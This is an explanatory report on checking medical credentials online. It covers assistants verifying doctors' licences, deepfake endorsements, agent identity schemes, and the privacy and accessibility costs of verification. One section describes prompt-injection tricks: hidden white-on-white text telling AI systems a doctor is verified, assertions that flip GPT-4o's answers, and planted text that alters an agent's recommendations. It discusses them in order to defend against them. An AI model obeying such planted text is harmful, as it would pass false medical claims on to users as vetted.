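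The results might differ for medical questions, but the risk is clear. If an assistant confirms Dr A's licence and then adds "verified cardiologist" to its notes, the advice could still be wrong, and the assistant has written itself the kind of message that misled those models.

### A procedure for checking

An assistant could avoid some of this by judging the advice before it learns anything about the speaker. It would remove the name and title from the claim, search for evidence, and record its conclusion. A separate process, which doesn't see that conclusion, would then check the speaker:

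1. Extract the claimed name, profession, specialty and place, along with any licence number. If the page gives no place, look for a hospital or clinic, or ask the user.
2. Query the registry for that profession in that place. Use an address from a list the assistant's developer maintains, since a link on the page could lead to a fake registry.
3. Separate people who share the name by comparing their specialty, city, training and licence number. If two entries still fit, treat the identity as unresolved.
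4. Read the licence's status and any disciplinary record, and note when the registry last updated them.
5. Look for a link between the licence holder and the account. Start from the registry entry or the employer's staff page and see whether it leads to the account. A link in the other direction proves little, because an impostor can link to a real hospital.
6. Compare the advice with the doctor's field.
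7. Combine the results with the earlier judgement of the evidence, and decide what to tell the user.

A credential is worth checking when an answer would depend on a named person's word, or when the user asks whether that person is genuine. Most questions don't need this check. If someone asks for the normal range of blood pressure, for example, the assistant can use a clinical guideline instead of relying on someone online who claims to be a doctor.

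### Three doctors, one procedure

One of the invented experts who promoted a diet app was "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman, MD, Endocrinologist". The advertisements give her specialty but no state, so the assistant searches national records by name. It may well find a real Elizabeth Hartman, because neither name is rare. Suppose the only match is a children's doctor in Ohio. Her specialty doesn't fit, and no web page, including her clinic's, connects her with the app. The assistant should report that it found no endocrinologist of that name and has not relied on the advice in the advertisements. It shouldn't mention the doctor in Ohio, who has nothing to do with them and could suffer if users thought she did.

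The deepfake of Divya Perumal, the Auckland eye surgeon, raises no doubts until step 5, because she is a registered eye specialist. The assistant would start from her register entry or her clinic and find nothing that leads to the advertisement. The advertisement could still be real, since doctors do appear in advertisements on other people's accounts. But the assistant has also judged the claim separately, and a single "miracle cure" for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia would fail no matter who recommended it. It can tell the user that the surgeon is real, that it found nothing showing she made the advertisement, and that no good evidence supports the treatment.

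A news search would have revealed the scam only after journalists had reported it, so it would not have helped the first patients who saw the advertisement.

Mehmet Oz is a real doctor who has given advice outside his speciality. Signal Loom's sample response shows his record, which lists thoracic surgery as his speciality and includes a New York licence number. In 2012 he promoted green coffee extract for weight loss on his television show. An assistant checking that episode would have to consult two New York agencies, because the education department licenses doctors and the health department disciplines them. Step 5 would be easy, since Oz was speaking on his own show.

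The mismatch in step 6 is a reason to look harder at the claim, but not to reject it, because a surgeon can read a weight-loss trial competently. The evidence for the claim is weak. A study often used to promote the extract had only 16 participants, and two of its authors retracted it in 2014 because they could no longer vouch for the data. An assistant would therefore give the user a better answer by looking up the study than by looking up the surgeon.

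### How the check can go wrong

A seller who expects assistants to check credentials can tailor a page to them. The simplest trick is a badge or caption such as "licence verified by the Texas Medical Board". A page can also contain hidden text addressed to AI systems, perhaps in white letters on a white background, stating that the doctor has already passed a check. Even a plain assertion can have a large effect. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, three doctors who unanimously backed a wrong answer changed 22.0% of GPT-4o's correct answers. When the prompt also stated that a clinical guideline supported the original answer, the figure fell to 0.7%, though the model never looked for the guideline. A supplement seller could use a similar statement to protect a false claim.

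The best defence is to treat everything on the page, including its badges, as a claim by whoever wrote it. The program that searches the registry should receive only the name, profession and place, so that instructions elsewhere on the page can't reach it. Developers may also be able to make the model less deferential. Kumar and Chopra identified a pattern of internal activity linked to the "verified source" note and removed it from three families of open models. The models then followed the wrong source 65 to 80 percentage points less often. A related intervention caused no detectable loss of accuracy on general knowledge and maths tests, though each test had only 200 to 300 questions.

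Old data can omit a new licence or a recent suspension. The assistant can at least give the date of the record, and it should check again when a user returns to the same question months later.

When a registry blocks software, as DocInfo has done, an AI assistant could mistake the error page for an empty result and conclude that the doctor has no licence. The assistant must report a failed search differently from a search that found no record.

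Even a search that works well will miss some real doctors who have married, moved or retired, or who use a shortened first name. Suppose an assistant checks 10,000 named doctors, of whom 100 are invented. It finds no entry for the invented ones, but it also misses 2% of the 9,900 real ones, which is 198 people. About 66% of the 298 doctors without an entry are therefore real, so an assistant that called all of them fake would be wrong about twice as often as it was right.

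A doctor could lose patients over a false accusation and never learn why. The assistant should therefore say exactly what it found and give the user a way to check it.

| What the assistant found | What it could tell the user |
|---|---|
| The registry blocked the search | "I couldn't check this licence. You can search the Texas Medical Board's website yourself." |
| No matching entry | "I found no matching licence in Texas. She may practise elsewhere or under another name." |
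| A matching entry, but no link to the account | "A doctor of this name has a licence, but I can't tell whether she made this video." |
| A matching entry and account, but advice outside her field | "She is a licensed surgeon. I found little evidence for this claim about weight loss." |
| A suspended licence | "The board's website listed her licence as suspended on 3 December." |

### When Dr A sends an agent

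In future, a patient's assistant may get advice from an AI agent run by Dr A's clinic instead of from a web page. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google, the clinic's agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists its name, its skills and how to connect to it. The clinic can sign the card digitally so that others can detect changes. But *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that no outside body confirms what the card contains. Anyone could therefore publish a card offering "advice from a licensed cardiologist", just as they could make that claim on a profile page.

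Xu and colleagues cite a security analysis showing that a malicious agent can win most of the tasks that other agents hand out by exaggerating its abilities on its card. It doesn't need to fake its identity.

A stronger system would connect the agent to Dr A's licence through a chain of signed statements:

1. The medical board issues Dr A a digital credential for her licence.
2. Dr A signs a second statement that identifies her agent's key, lists what the agent may do and gives an end date.
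3. The agent signs a fresh challenge from the patient's assistant, as Dr A's wallet would for a platform.
4. The assistant checks the signatures, the current status of Dr A's licence, and whether the request falls within the agent's permissions.

If Dr A's agent passes part of the job to another agent, it should pass on no more permissions than it has. An agent that may only book appointments could not authorise another to discuss drug doses. According to Otsuka and colleagues, there is still no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain of delegation trace the permissions back to the person who first granted them. Whether Dr A may let software give medical advice in her name at all depends on the law where the patient lives.

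The chain shows that Dr A authorised the agent, but not that the agent is reasoning properly. Otsuka and colleagues explain that existing methods authenticate the "container", such as a key or certificate, and not the model, its instructions or its next action. Someone could change the agent's recommendations by planting text in a document it reads, and its credentials would remain valid. One proposed design ties the credential to a hash of the model, so that swapping the model would invalidate the credential, but the same model can give different answers to the same question. They conclude that none of these methods can verify whether an agent's reasoning is "genuine or adversarially manipulated".

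AgentDID, the login system that Xu and colleagues designed, goes a little further by making an agent provide evidence of its current condition, such as its context and workload. This evidence could expose an agent that claims abilities it no longer has, but it wouldn't show that an agent in good working order had misread a patient's kidney results. In their tests on a public blockchain test network, operations took seconds and network fees were less than a dollar.

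The patient's assistant can do only a version of the message check. It can verify that the agent belongs to Dr A, but not whether she would agree with this answer. For a serious decision, such as stopping a heart drug, she would have to read and sign the answer herself.

### Should an assistant care about the licence at all?

One objection to the whole procedure is that an assistant should judge the evidence for a claim, not the speaker's licence. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can find the features of news stories that bias readers, treats a credential as a problem when it substitutes for evidence, as when "a leading nutrition expert" warns that a new formula is potentially devastating for children. The credential is not a problem if the expert led a study of 4,200 people and is reporting its results. An assistant can look up that study, and should reach the same conclusion even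 if the expert's licence has lapsed.

For general claims about health, there is a strong case for checking the evidence instead of the speaker's licence. The green coffee advice would have passed a licence check, and a patient with no licence may describe good evidence accurately. Relying on evidence also avoids excluding scientists and others whose work needs no licence.

But models cannot yet judge medical arguments reliably. Zhu and colleagues also tested messages that gave reasons for their answers. A fabricated explanation without a professional title moved GPT-4o from a correct answer to a wrong one in 31.2% of trials, compared with 3.8% for a title without an explanation. Valid explanations corrected 93.5% of the model's initial errors. GPT-4o gave more weight to reasons than to titles, as the objection recommends, but it could not reliably tell valid reasons from fabricated ones.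 The study dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

References alone don't solve the problem, because AI can invent those too. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which GPT-4o wrote six reviews on mental health topics, and 35 of its 176 citations were to works that didn't exist. An assistant can look up a citation as easily as a licence, but it then has to read the study, which is harder.

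A second argument against licence checks draws on Lovén (2026), who argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that professional licences certify human judgement, which used to be scarce, and that AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost. If an assistant can suggest a diagnosis as well as many doctors can, checking whether a doctor on the web has a licence may seem pointless.

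When only trained people could write a convincing medical explanation, the writing itself was some evidence of training. Now anyone can generate one, so readers need other evidence that the writer knows medicine, and a licence provides some. Lovén expects verification and legitimacy to become scarcer as judgement becomes abundant, and notes that patients still need a licensed physician to prescribe.

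A licence also provides accountability, which good evidence can't. A medical board can discipline Dr A, and a patient she has harmed can sue her, but nobody can suspend the licence of "Dr Hartman". *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) similarly argues that the law can hold people responsible for what an AI agent does only if it can connect each action to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Lovén suggests a new kind of credential that would make its holder strictly liable for any AI-produced work they sign, even if they had been careful. A patient who saw Dr A's signature on her agent's advice would then know that she was liable for it.

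Accountability matters less for a video than for a consultation, because viewers are rarely the speaker's patients. For a general question about a supplement, an assistant should rely mainly on trials. The licence matters more when a user is about to change a dose or send someone their medical records, because published trials are no substitute for examining that user, and somebody needs to be responsible for the decision.

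Checking a licence can also be worthwhile when a valid one would add almost nothing to the advice's credibility, because a false claim to hold one is a strong reason to doubt the person's other claims. Someone who has lied about being a cardiologist may also have lied about the patients they treated, the results they saw and the company paying them.

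## What does verification cost in privacy, and whom does it shut out?

Verification can expose professionals to fraud and harassment. It also shuts out experts without a licence and licensed professionals who can't pass an identity check. A label that confirms a speaker's profession without showing their name avoids some of these harms, but it makes it harder to report a bad doctor or to tell a real doctor from a deepfake of them.

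### What registries already give away

Some practice addresses in the public NPI registry are clinicians' homes. Therapists who worked only by video often had no other address to give, because CMS did not accept a post office box in that field until April 2024. CMS changed the rule after clinicians raised concerns about their own and their families' privacy and safety, according to its *National Plan and Provider Enumeration System (NPPES) Data Changes* (2024). Clinicians who were already registered must replace their home address themselves, and anyone who downloaded an earlier copy of the registry still has it.

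States have different rules on disclosing professionals' home addresses. Massachusetts publishes a doctor's home address if she gives no business address, according to the Massachusetts Board of Registration in Medicine's *Policy on Release of Physician Addresses* (1998). The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* keep it confidential unless she has given it as her public contact address. Arizona's boards must let professionals opt out of having a home address disclosed, under the Arizona Legislature's *Address of record; disclosure; telephone number or email address; definition*.

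A viewer checking a video rarely needs a street address, since the city is usually enough to tell one Dr Julia Mitchell from another. Former patients have a better reason to want one. The California Court of Appeal pointed out in *Lorig v. Medical Board* (2000) that a public address helps them find their medical records. Arizona meets that need more privately by requiring professionals who keep patient records to give their board a phone number or email address, which the board passes on to patients looking for their records.

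### Fake prescriptions in real doctors' names

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) warned in *Diversion News December 2024* (2024) of a more dangerous use of clinicians' identities. It reported that pharmacies had filled tens of thousands of fake electronic prescriptions without the knowledge of the clinicians named on them.

Benjamin Washington, who was sentenced to 65 months in prison in January 2026, led a group that collected dozens of doctors' names, dates of birth, addresses, NPIs and DEA registration numbers, which doctors need to prescribe controlled drugs. The group obtained fake driving licences in the doctors' names and paid corrupt phone company employees to transfer the doctors' phone numbers. It then opened prescribing accounts and issued at least 5,600 prescriptions for drugs such as oxycodone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California's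 *Maryland Man Sentenced to More Than 5 Years in Federal Prison*.

The public registry could have supplied only part of this. It withholds dates of birth and Social Security numbers, as Brown University notes. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call with Joseph Cox* (2024), a reporter who investigated similar schemes says that criminals looked up the NPI, took personal details from leaked credit-bureau data, and tricked people into revealing DEA numbers. According to Drug Topics' *How Individuals are Committing E-Prescription Fraud* (2024), a DEA investigator told pharmacists that thieves usually get clinicians' identities through the dark web. The Kansas Hospital Association's *e-Prescribing Fraud Now Prevalent* also lists mail theft as a method.

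Hiding every NPI would therefore have slowed these criminals only slightly. The holder check was the more serious failure, because a fake driving licence and a hijacked phone number were enough to open an account. A social media platform that relied on the same evidence could have given Washington's group a "licensed doctor" label for each victim.

The damage can also happen quickly. One fraudulent account in a kidney specialist's name sent almost 850 prescriptions in 72 hours, according to GovCIO Media's *DEA Highlights Industry Role to Combat Rising Prescription Fraud*. A quarterly check would come far too late to stop this.

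Public information can also help catch the fraud. Drug Topics describes a pharmacist who searched for the phone number and office address on an unusual prescription and found they belonged to unrelated businesses. If doctors' real practice details were secret, a pharmacist would have less to check a prescription against.

### From a licence file to a front door

In 2022, Joanne Rosen and a colleague published a study of an anti-abortion website that listed more than 1,000 American abortion providers. The site showed photographs of 88% of the doctors in their sample and home addresses for 41%, according to Relias Media's *Abortion Providers and Patients Under Threat of Privacy Breaches*. The most common source was state medical licensing files, which people can obtain through public records requests.

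These files contain much more than an online registry entry and can run to dozens of pages. *Providers Can Take Action to Help Prevent Doxing* reports that Rosen wants boards to release only a short summary with the doctor's credentials and licence status. That would be enough for a licence check, but it would not help the doctors already on the website. According to the news site Context, the law offers few remedies when the information came from a public records request.

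Abortion providers have had nails put in their tyres, rocks thrown through their windows and protests outside their homes, and strangers have written to their neighbours about their work (*Privacy Breaches and Reputation Terrorism Plague Abortion Providers*). Few other professionals face that much hostility, but in a survey of 464 American doctors that Tricia Pendergrast and colleagues published in 2021, 23% reported personal attacks on social media.

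Some people use the complaints system to attack professionals. *Urologists and social media* describes outsiders who joined closed Facebook groups, made up mainly of doctors, to screenshot posts about the Israel–Gaza war and report the writers to Ahpra, the Australian regulator. A few of those complaints may have had merit, but displaying a registration number on an account makes its owner an easy target for complaints that have none.

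### Prescribers whose names stay off the label

In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, for allegedly prescribing abortion pills to a pregnant minor in Louisiana. New York's governor said Louisiana authorities had identified Carpenter from the label on the pill bottle, according to the New York State Senate's *NY law will omit doctors' names from abortion pills*.

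Within days, New York changed its law to let prescribers of the abortion drugs mifepristone and misoprostol ask the pharmacy to print their practice's name or address on the label instead of their own name. The prescriber must tell the patient about the substitution (FindLaw, *Patient notification of prescription label change*). Normally, a pharmacist who leaves the prescriber's name off a label risks a misdemeanour charge (Williams, 2026, *Labeling Mifepristone and Misoprostol*).

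Maine, Massachusetts, Vermont and Washington had passed similar laws by September 2025, according to Michigan Public's *California considers allowing doctors to prescribe abortion drugs anonymously* (2025). California went further with the California Legislature's *CA AB260*, which lets the label omit the names of the patient, the prescriber and the pharmacy. The pharmacist instead keeps a log, which the police can't inspect without a subpoena and the pharmacist may not disclose to anyone from another state.

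Supporters want more states to offer this choice. A doctor who testified for such a bill in New York said a pseudonym on the label could be a matter of life and death, according to Ms. Magazine's *Antiabortion Extremists Can’t Target Abortion Pill Prescribers* (2026). Opponents also describe the issue as one of life and death, but their concern is for the patient. In a letter quoted in The Federalist's *Doctors* (2025), an association of anti-abortion obstetricians warned that a patient with complications may lose time trying to find out who prescribed the drug.

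New York's version partly addresses that worry, because the patient can still call the practice. Calling doesn't help much if she wants to complain about the individual doctor and the practice won't name the doctor.

Massachusetts also protects some professionals without hiding their names. Victims of domestic violence or other crimes, and people who provide family planning services, can ask the state to keep their home address, workplace and place of education out of public records. The Massachusetts Bureau of Health Professions Licensure explains the process in *How to request health profession license information confidentiality*. A viewer can still check whether such a person has a licence, but the missing workplace makes it harder to link the licence holder to an account.

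### Copies of passports and faces

Identity proofing can leave companies holding copies of people's identity documents and images of their faces. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had got into a customer support system run by an outside company and might have seen photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The users had sent the photographs to appeal decisions about their age.

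Appeals are a particular weakness, because people the software rejects often have to send more documents to a human reviewer. In the earlier example of an American platform that checked every doctor and nurse, 62,000 real professionals would have to do this. They would temporarily lose their label and face a greater risk of identity theft than colleagues who passed the first time.

A doctor's documents are especially useful to a fraudster. *Medical insurance fraud doctors identity info for sale on dark web marketplace* (2019) describes a listing that included a medical licence, a DEA licence and scans of a passport and a driving licence. Nothing indicates that the documents came from a platform, and nobody had bought them when the article appeared. But a buyer could have used them to pass any check that asked only for uploaded documents.

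Platforms could share one specialist firm so that fewer companies held copies, but a single breach would then affect more people. Age checks already rely heavily on one firm. Porcelli notes that in the US states that require them, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that verify, and it often asks for face photographs and government documents. People can't change their faces after a breach as they would a password, but whoever does the check could reduce the danger by deleting the images and keeping only the result and the date.

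### Speaking as a doctor without giving a name

In 2013 Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) told doctors who identified themselves as doctors on public social media to give their names too. More than 4,000 people signed a petition calling the guidance "draconian", according to Duggleby's *Doctors, anonymity and the GMC*. The GMC replied that it had written "should", not "must", and that doctors could still raise concerns.

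Peter English, a doctor who always posted under his own name, told Duggleby he believed several thoughtful anonymous colleagues had stopped posting because of the General Medical Council (GMC) guidance, though this is only one doctor's impression. He also said readers are less likely to recognise a patient in a story if they don't know which doctor or hospital it came from. English wanted the GMC to say that doctors should "usually" identify themselves, and its current guidance, *Using social media as a medical professional*, does. It explains that this helps people verify a doctor's expertise, and warns that anonymous posts can often be traced.

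Gunter (2013) argued in *Why doctors should be allowed to post anonymously online* that nobody should believe medical information without a source and a date, whether or not the writer gives a name. This rule works well for claims that readers can check. For example, William Gosset, a Guinness brewery employee, published a statistical test in 1908 as "Student", and other statisticians could follow the mathematics without knowing who he was.

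Readers can't check a whistleblower's report by looking up a study. If an anonymous account says a hospital ward has run out of masks, they need some reason to think the writer has been on the ward, and proof that she is a nurse would be a start. But she could lose her job if she gave her name. In March 2020 Ming Lin, an emergency doctor in Washington State, criticised his hospital's Covid-19 precautions on Facebook under his own name, and lost his post there that month. If people believed only named accounts, a colleague with the same complaint would have to take the same risk or be ignored.

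Newspapers and broadcasters have long protected sources' privacy by quoting them without naming them. Michigan Public quotes an unnamed New York doctor who prescribes abortion pills and feared legal action, and Diamond and Ence Morse quote an unnamed doctor whose Social Security number CMS had exposed. Readers rely on the journalists to have checked that each source is a doctor.

### Experts with no licence to show

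Many people know a great deal about a subject that licensed professionals also discuss, but have no current licence in it.

| Who | Why a licence check fails | What could support their claim instead |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | Most sciences don't license anyone | Publications and a university staff page |
| Foreign-trained doctors | They may not yet have a licence where they live now | The register in the country where they trained or practised |
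| Retired doctors and nurses | The licence may have lapsed | An old registry entry, or a former employer |
| Patients with long experience | No licence exists for it | Good sources and a record of accurate posts |

Katalin Karikó, a biochemist, shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Medicine for work that led to the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. A medical board would have no record of her. In the late 1980s American AIDS activists, most of them without scientific training, learned enough about drug trials to help change how researchers ran them.

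Retired clinicians may be missing from the NPI registry too, because it leaves out anyone who has deactivated their number, according to an older CMS notice. A platform that ranked every labelled account above every unlabelled one would push a retired surgeon and a biochemist like Karikó down the page along with the fakes.

### Who can't get through the identity check?

Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to American government services. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed blind and low-vision participants. The paper gives the number of participants as 16 in some places and 13 in others.

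Photographing an identity document was a common obstacle. One participant lost access to her Social Security account because every picture she uploaded failed an automatic quality check. She received no usable explanation and no alternative. Another braced the camera at elbow height, then ran the photograph through text-recognition software to check that he had captured the right side of the card. Some had to start again whenever they left the page to fetch a one-time code from their email.

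Blind or low-vision people who can't complete verification alone often ask a sighted helper, who then sees their private details. At a government office with an inaccessible terminal, one participant had to say her Social Security number aloud. Several participants preferred to verify by phone, but companies may stop accepting that because AI can now clone voices.

The study covers public benefits, and its sample is too small to give a failure rate for nurses on a social media site. But platforms use similar document photographs and face checks, and their average error rate could be low even if the rate for blind professionals is much higher. Suppose 1% of the 6.2 million doctors and nurses in the earlier example have serious sight loss, and 30% of that group, or 18,600 people, fail the checks. If the platform wrongly rejects 62,000 professionals in total, its overall error rate is only 1%,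 but people with serious sight loss make up 30% of those rejected.

Checking people once would help more than checking them on every site. A board could issue a digital credential in person, with trained staff to help, and the professional could then unlock it with a fingerprint. Oommen and Sharma cite a survey of 325 blind and low-vision people in 12 countries, who rated fingerprints the most accessible way to unlock a phone or an app.

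### Three ways to show a licence

Suppose a nurse wants readers to know that she is a nurse. The platform could verify this in one of three ways, which reveal different things about her.

| Design | What the platform learns | What the public learns | What the board learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public name and number | Her name and licence number, plus her identity documents if it does a holder check | Her name, her number and everything in her registry entry | Nothing from the label itself, but it can connect her posts to her licence |
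| Platform-held check with a plain label | Her name, licence and usually her identity documents | That she is a licensed nurse | That the platform looked her up, if it asks the board directly |
| Credential that proves only the profession | That she is a licensed nurse | That she is a licensed nurse | That it issued her a credential, but not where she uses it |

If she is criticising her hospital, the first design reveals her identity to her employer. The second protects her only as long as the platform resists hackers, curious staff and court orders. The third protects her best, but the credential formats now in use leave traces that the platform and the board could compare.

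A label that omits a person's name can still identify them if it is too precise. "Licensed nurse" describes millions of Americans, but "children's heart surgeon in Vermont" might describe only one or two.

The third design also makes it easy to fake agreement. One nurse could open ten accounts, each with a truthful label, and appear to be ten nurses. Porcelli's scheme for proving that website visitors are human deals with a similar problem by limiting how many identities a person can have on one site. In its ideal form, which nobody can deploy yet, each person has one pseudonym per site. A platform could then block a nurse who broke its rules without learning her name, and she couldn't return under another pseudonym.

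### What a hidden name costs patients and deepfake victims

A medical board can't investigate a doctor whose name it doesn't have. If the doctor's name and licence number are public, a patient who follows dangerous advice can file a complaint the same day. If only the platform has the name, the patient has to persuade the platform to give it to the board, and the platform may insist on a court order. If the credential proves only that the person is a doctor, the platform doesn't have the name either.

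A platform could copy California's pharmacy log by keeping the name from the public and releasing it to the board after a serious complaint. But the nurse's hospital could file a complaint just to find out who she is. Someone independent of both would have to decide which complaints justify releasing the name.

Nameless labels could also help people who make deepfakes. Suppose a dishonest doctor rents out her credential to someone who posts the fake video of Divya Perumal, the Auckland eye surgeon. Under the third design, Perumal's face would appear beside a genuine "licensed doctor" label. If the label included a public name, it would show the dishonest doctor's, and viewers might notice that it wasn't Perumal's.

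A named account also gives victims of impersonation a place to deny a fake. When an altered TikTok video showed the British doctor Gemma Newman selling vitamin capsules, she warned her followers on Instagram, according to EMARKETER's *AI doctor deepfakes are surging on social media*. A doctor who posted anonymously would have had to reveal her identity to do the same.

Being well known also makes a doctor worth impersonating. Christopher Gardner, a nutrition scientist whose voice scammers had cloned, wondered whether all his educational videos had merely given them material. In a survey that EMARKETER cites, about 45% of doctors who don't post on social media said the risks outweighed the rewards.

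A platform could reduce the conflict by basing how much someone must reveal on what they post. A nurse who writes about conditions on her ward could have a label without displaying her name. An account that shows a doctor's face, or uses a doctor's endorsement to sell something, would have to display the name on the licence.
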